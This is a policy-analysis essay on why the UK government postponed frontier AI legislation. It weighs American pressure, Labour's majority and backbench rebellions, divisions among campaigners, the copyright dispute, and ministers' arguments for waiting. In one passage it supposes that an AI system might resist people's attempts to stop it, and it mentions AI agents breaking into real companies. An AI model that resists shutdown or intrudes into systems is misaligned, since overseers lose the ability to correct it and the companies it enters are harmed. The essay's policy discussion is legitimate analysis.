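One way the United States could have influenced the delay is through direct pressure, with an American official asking ministers to drop the bill or making it an issue in the trade talks. There is no known public record of such a request. Vance's speech comes closest, but he aimed it at governments in general. Letters from the American embassy or the negotiators' papers could settle the matter.

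Alternatively, ministers might have guessed that Washington would object and held back without being asked. The Guardian's report and Starmer's remarks both support this, though neither proves it. Such a decision would leave little evidence because nobody would have had to make a threat. The most useful evidence would be officials' private advice to ministers and the dates on any drafts. If officials shelved an almost finished bill in late January 2025, that would point to Washington. If they had only an outline by then, slow preparation would be a more likely cause.

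There are signs of the same caution under Andy Burnham. In December 2026 he was preparing to take over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of a Politico report, said he would probably avoid any substantial move on his AI pact there and start private talks instead, because the diplomacy was delicate. The report relies on unnamed insiders and concerns an international agreement rather than a British bill, but it describes a government adjusting its timing to an anticipated American reaction.

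The main rival explanation is that ministers would have done the same under any president. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, argue that the light touch came from Labour's own preoccupation with growth. Kyle commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford in the government's first months, well before the American election. In the plan, published in January 2025, Clifford treated light regulation as a strength and warned against losing Britain's advantage over more heavily regulated places. Ministers also pressed regulators in general to support growth. They forced out the chair of the competition authority and replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology industry.

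Critch and Luke are right that this policy did not begin with Trump. But the policy does not fully explain the delay, because ministers published the plan in the same month that they told MPs a frontier AI law was necessary. They evidently thought they could have both the plan and the law. Critch and Luke also write that the government was keenly aware that the heads of AI companies would be less likely to invest if Britain regulated models more tightly. Most of those people run American companies, so the fear of losing investment is part of both explanations.

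Britain's deference may reflect fear of American AI companies, fear of the American government, or both. A Democratic victory in 2024 would have reduced fear of the government but probably not of the companies, since OpenAI and Google would still have chosen where to put their offices and data centres. Official advice from before November 2024 would help distinguish the two. If civil servants were already warning that a testing law would drive investment away, Trump's election mattered less than the Guardian's story implies.

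The fear of losing investment had some basis, since the Centre for the Governance of AI had counted delayed model releases. In the Lords in November 2025, a peer who advises AI businesses said that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies and could cost up to €500,000 a year for a high-risk system. He cited only "recent analysis", but the minister called it an extremely good point. His figures concern a law that covers many ordinary uses of AI, whereas the short British bill, as the press described it, applied only to large models. The bill should therefore have imposed no direct costs on a start-up that sold recruitment software.

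On this evidence, ministers probably worried about the American reaction in early 2025, which probably made it easier to postpone a bill that was not ready. There is much less reason to think the United States stopped a bill that would otherwise have passed.

### American states and the European Union

Other governments legislated despite opposition from the US federal government. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI. Slaughter and May's article, which draws on the American law firm Cravath, describes several executive orders that Trump issued to limit what the states could do. Legislators in 46 states had nevertheless introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026. The EU, whose rules Vance had attacked in Paris, kept the duties it imposes on developers of general-purpose models.

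These cases show that a government could defy the administration and still have an AI law, but Britain might have faced worse consequences for doing so. Trump cannot put a tariff on California, and California does not need a trade deal with him. He can threaten a state's federal funding or challenge its laws in court, but he cannot repeal them by executive order. Many of the leading developers are also based in California, which gives the state leverage over them that Britain lacks.

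The EU is exposed to tariffs, but it negotiates as a bloc with a much larger market than Britain's and can retaliate on the same scale. Its AI Act was also already law when Trump returned to office, so European leaders only had to leave it in place. Even that took some resolve, because more than 150 large companies asked in July 2025 for a pause in the Act's introduction, as Viscount Camrose reminded the Lords. To legislate, British ministers would have had to start a new quarrel with Washington in the middle of a trade negotiation.

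Britain also relies heavily on the companies it might have regulated. American firms dominate the cloud services that British businesses and public bodies use. Mondaq's *AI Governance At A Crossroads* warns that a government in this position may find it commercially difficult to enforce its own rules. AISI's work depends on American goodwill too. A peer told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. A minister might reasonably have hesitated to risk that goodwill for a law requiring companies to do what several were already doing.

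The same dependence is also an argument for legislating, because a government that relies on goodwill has little to fall back on when that goodwill runs out. The Americans blocked foreign testers from certain models later that year. By October Kanishka Narayan was calling dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power", saying that if the state could not control the technology it relied on, neither could the people it represented. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

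A week later the government tabled its AI clause for the cyber security bill. On Smith's reading, the clause could apply to companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, ministers were by then willing to seek some powers over American developers while Trump was president. Nobody can say how Washington would have reacted to such powers in 2025, because ministers published no proposal for them that year.

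## Domestic reasons why the pressure did not produce a law

Even if the US government had been indifferent, supporters of an AI law would have faced a British government with a very large majority, and they disagreed among themselves about what the law should do. In mid-2025 ministers also tied the safety bill to the dispute over copyright. Some analysts and businesses shared ministers' arguments for waiting.

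### How many Labour MPs would have had to rebel

Just after the 2024 election, about 90 Labour MPs would have had to vote with the opposition to defeat the government. Resignations and suspensions soon reduced that number a little. Full Fact's *When was the last time a government bill was defeated* (2025) gives Labour a working majority of 165 on 1 July 2025. A working majority excludes MPs who do not vote, such as the Speaker and the MPs of Sinn Féin, an Irish republican party that does not take its seats. With every voting MP present and the opposition united, 83 Labour MPs could have defeated the government by voting against it.

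The Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government’s majority?* puts the working majority at 167 in August 2026 and the number of rebels needed to defeat the government at 83. The correct number is 84, because 83 rebels voting with the opposition would still leave the government ahead by 320 votes to 319.

Fewer rebels would do on a day when many MPs were away. The government's margin varied a lot in the four Commons votes on Baroness Kidron's copyright amendments:

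| Date in 2025 | Government's margin | Labour MPs who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 126 | 64 |
| 22 May | 71 | 36 |
| 3 June | 130 | 66 |
| 10 June | 114 | 58 |

The margins come from two websites that track MPs' votes: TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) for 14 May and 10 June, and Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 210* and *Division No. 206* for the other two. The figure of thirty-six rebels is for 22 May, a Thursday, when only about half of MPs voted. If the whips, who organise a party's votes, had expected a revolt, they would have called in more of their own side, and more rebels would have been needed.

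TheyWorkForYou records no Labour MP voting against the government on 14 May or 10 June. Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 200* shows one on 14 May, perhaps because it labels MPs by the party they belonged to later. Labour had suspended several MPs in 2024 and readmitted most of them afterwards. Even the Labour committee chairs who pressed for an AI law voted with the government on copyright, Liam Byrne on 14 May and Chi Onwurah on 10 June.

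More than 100 Labour MPs missed each of those two votes, and some may have stayed away in protest. But Keir Starmer was absent on 14 May, and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, missed both. In *Rebel Rebel*, a survey of Labour revolts under Starmer, Cowley warns that absences prove nothing, because the record does not show who had permission to be away.

The safety campaigners nominally had more MPs behind them. By May 2026, about 46 MPs from several parties had signed ControlAI's statement. Even if all of them had been Labour MPs willing to defy the whips, the campaign would have been almost 40 votes short of a majority in a full House.

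Labour MPs were willing to rebel on other subjects. Cowley counts 45 revolts in 515 votes between July 2024 and April 2026, the highest rate in the first session of any newly elected single-party government since 1945. The largest, over welfare cuts, involved 49 MPs. Apart from the revolts on the welfare bill, only one involved more than 20. The exception came in January 2026, when 26 Labour MPs voted against stricter rules on protests at life sciences sites after pressure groups had organised a letter-writing campaign. AI never produced a revolt of that size.

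The welfare dispute shows how backbenchers can change a policy without winning a vote. The Week's *Backbench rebellions and broken promises* estimated that around 80 rebels could defeat the welfare bill. Fearing defeat, ministers dropped the bill's most disputed part a few hours before the vote. White, in *Parliament has changed*, credited a well-run backbench campaign. But MPs could put pressure on ministers by threatening to defeat the welfare bill because ministers wanted it. There was no frontier AI bill to defeat, and people who wanted one would have had no reason to block it.

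Copyright offered a better opportunity because ministers needed the data bill, but MPs made less use of it than peers did. According to TheyWorkForYou, on 7 May 2025 MPs voted 286 to 88 against a new clause that would have required ministers to make regulations on AI developers' compliance with copyright law. More than 230 opposition MPs could vote, so most of them did not support the clause.

Peers had the votes, but a majority in the Lords can only amend or delay the government's bills. The data bill went back and forth between the Houses for about five weeks, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*. If peers had held out until the bill fell, ministers would have lost their data reforms, but artists would still have had no transparency law. Peers could also pass their own bill, as they did with Lord Holmes's in 2024, but the Commons could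 leave it undebated.

### What each group wanted

These numbers would not have mattered if ministers had wanted to legislate. They may have been reluctant partly because a bill for one group of campaigners would have left the others dissatisfied.

| Supporters | What the law would do | Who would have duties | Would a short law on frontier testing have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes | Create an AI Authority and require AI officers, labels and audits | Every business that develops or uses AI | No, because he was mainly concerned with AI already in use |
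| Baroness Kidron and the creative industries | Make developers disclose the works they copy | Companies that train AI | No, because it would not cover copyright |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Ban some uses and require prior approval for others | The whole supply chain | No, because simple systems can also violate rights |
| Byrne's business committee | Require independent checks and allow a regulator to pause training or block release | Developers of high-risk systems | Partly, because it would give access but no power to stop a model |
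| ControlAI and Alex Sobel | Ban superintelligence and control the steps towards it | AI developers and their suppliers | It would have gone some way towards their request in 2025, but not the ban they wanted in 2026 |

Most of these demands are compatible. One act could require companies to list the books they had copied and submit their models for testing, and require employers to tell job applicants that an algorithm had assessed them. The EU's AI Act already combines duties for high-risk systems with bans on certain practices, according to Mondaq.

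Sobel's proposed ban is the hardest to combine with the other proposals. Byrne's committee wanted a regulator that would let developers go ahead once they had shown they could control the risks. Sobel's bill would have made building a superintelligence a crime whatever precautions the developer took. Parliament could have allowed most models under supervision and banned only the most dangerous, but it would have had to decide which models were dangerous enough to ban.

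The groups also disagreed about who should enforce the law, with proposals ranging from a coordinating authority to the home secretary.

Disclosure was the demand these groups came closest to sharing. Artists wanted companies to say which works they had copied, safety campaigners wanted them to say what their tests had found, and Holmes and the human rights committee wanted people to know when an organisation used AI on them. A disclosure law could have given each of them something. It would not have satisfied ControlAI for long, because a company could disclose that it was building a superintelligence and still continue building it.

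Some supporters also misremembered what Labour had promised. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, calls the manifesto pledge "a comprehensive AI Bill", although the sentence he quotes covers only a handful of companies. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, said in the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that an act should settle who is liable when AI fails or discriminates. A short bill on frontier testing would have disappointed both, and ministers may have doubted it would bring them much credit.

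Still, these divisions are a poor excuse for publishing nothing. Labour had already chosen one of the demands and put it in its manifesto, and novelists who wanted to be paid had no reason to oppose tests for biological weapons. The divisions did more harm to the campaign for the short bill, because most people who wanted an AI law wanted a different one. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, Holmes complained in spring 2026 that the government had said it needed new laws on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots, but was planning neither separate bills nor a general one.

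### Did copyright strengthen the safety bill or delay it?

Peter Kyle's decision in June 2025 to combine copyright with safety could have helped the AI bill. The creative industries had public support and a majority in the Lords, which the safety campaigners lacked. They had also just failed to secure transparency in the data bill and were looking for another chance to secure it. The MPA, which represents music publishers, said that the reports ministers had promised were "not a meaningful concession".

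Artists' support for the bill depended on how it treated copyright, and ministers still preferred an opt-out, which would let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the rights holder objected. If ministers had put the opt-out in the bill, artists would have fought the whole bill, and the safety duties might have been lost too.

There is more evidence that the merger delayed the safety bill. Ministers had 11,500 responses to study and a legal deadline of March 2026 to report on copyright. Getty Images' copyright case against Stability AI also went to trial in the week that Parliament agreed the data bill, and TechRepublic's *UK Passes Data Bill Without Controversial AI Copyright Clause* suggested that the government might want to see the result. None of this was relevant to whether AISI should be able to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Yet in November 2025 a minister told peers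 that it was too early to decide on AI legislation while talks about copyright continued.

The merger cannot explain the whole delay. The short bill had missed its unofficial Christmas target six months before Kyle widened it, and ministers had no draft in February. If copyright had been the only thing holding up the safety duties, ministers could have returned to the short bill in March 2026, when they dropped the opt-out. But the King's Speech two months later contained no AI bill.

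The merger probably delayed the safety bill by about nine months, and it gave ministers a respectable reason not to act during that time. Kanishka Narayan was still citing copyright law in September 2026 as a reason not to legislate on superintelligence.

### Ministers' case for waiting

Ministers had four main arguments against a frontier AI law. These arguments could be right, but they do not explain why the government changed course, because ministers could have made all four in July 2024, when the government said it would seek to legislate.

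**AI changes too fast for legislation to keep up.** The attack on Hugging Face is the best example. If Parliament had passed an act in 2024 requiring checks before release, the act might have missed the attack, and Parliament would then have had to find time to amend the law. City AM reported that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, also preferred working with companies over rushed legislation.

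However, an act could require developers to give AISI access to their models and report serious incidents without describing the technology in detail, leaving the technical thresholds to regulations that ministers can update. The government took this approach in its AI clause for the cyber security bill. Rapid progress is also a reason to start early, because a consultation and a bill together can easily take more than a year, and ministers who wait until AI stops changing may never legislate. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Andy Burnham accepted that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’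 of frontier AI* (2026).

**Existing regulators know their fields.** A financial regulator understands how banks lend, and a medicines regulator knows how to judge a diagnostic tool. A new AI regulator would have to learn both subjects and might contradict the specialists. Mondaq calls the theory behind relying on existing regulators "sound", but finds that guidance is patchy and businesses' obligations vary between sectors. Holmes pointed out that some sectors have no regulator at all, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen for over a decade.

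The case for specialist regulators counts strongly against a single regulator for all AI, since ministers could solve the budget problem without a new law. It counts much less against the short bill because, as Hansen notes, the existing agencies do not focus on the companies that design the models.

AISI has no legal powers but already gets access by consent. It has given Britain "the best technical team in any government in the West", according to an AI adviser quoted by The Spectator Australia. Companies might respond to a legal duty by handing over only what the law required.

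Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can withhold a model just when the government most needs access, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026. Two months later Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A law could leave the voluntary work in place and apply only when a company refused access. Ministers reasonably worry that legal powers would damage their relationship with companies, but their own officials threatened companies with legislation that September, apparently because they thought some pressure would help.

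**A British law cannot bind developers abroad.** Most frontier models come from the United States, and a model trained there could help someone attack a British hospital even if its developer never sold it in Britain. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argued that Britain "cannot and should not" compete to train frontier models and should concentrate on using AI well. If Britain follows that advice, a law on training would apply to few companies other than Google DeepMind.

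Parliament could regulate sales instead. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU, and a British act could require tests of any frontier model on sale in Britain. Developers might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, which would be a real loss to British users. The law would not reach a model that its developer kept inside an American laboratory, but it would cover the models that British hospitals and banks buy. If the companies are as cooperative as ministers say, a legal duty to keep cooperating should be only a small burden on them.

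### Business opinion and the growth agenda

Businesses did not uniformly support the government's approach. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cited a Barclays finding that 62% of executives saw Britain as a more attractive base than Europe, but also described uncertainty about regulation as one of the biggest drags on growth. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors said that good governance "isn't a brake pedal". Companies seem to have liked light rules but disliked not knowing how long they would last.

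Other critics thought campaigners were exaggerating the danger. A writer for UnHerd (2026) noted that humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and volcanoes, and was sceptical that a superintelligence would be worse. None of those disasters had goals, so they are a poor guide to an AI system that might resist people's attempts to stop it. The objection also applies mainly to Sobel's ban. The case for a testing law does not depend on the risk of extinction, since AI agents have already broken into real companies.

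The Labour politician who wrote for LabourList blamed the delay on "competing priorities". That is plausible, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that the government's 2026 programme included the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions. Industry groups welcomed this but still wanted more clarity. Ministers found parliamentary time for a bill that would relax the rules on AI but not for the one that would have created new duties, which is some of the best evidence that they put growth first.

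### Mixed messages in autumn 2026

Ministers also disagreed about how worried to be. Breese reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. She described lawmakers as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with the harm AI was already doing.

Burnham told Labour's conference that he wanted a new global code for AI. But Narayan complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). About a week before the conference, Narayan (2026) had assured Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied writing to his Cabinet colleagues about AI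 regulation, saying he had only published an article in The Times.

These remarks show different attitudes to the risk, but they are not evidence that one minister demanded a bill and another blocked it. They also came too late to explain why no bill appeared in 2024 or 2025.

Lack of attention alone may explain why Burnham's first months in office produced no AI law. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, warned in July that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times's view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. The writer Tom Ough, also quoted there, believed that Burnham became seriously concerned only in late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions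 and AISI's letter.
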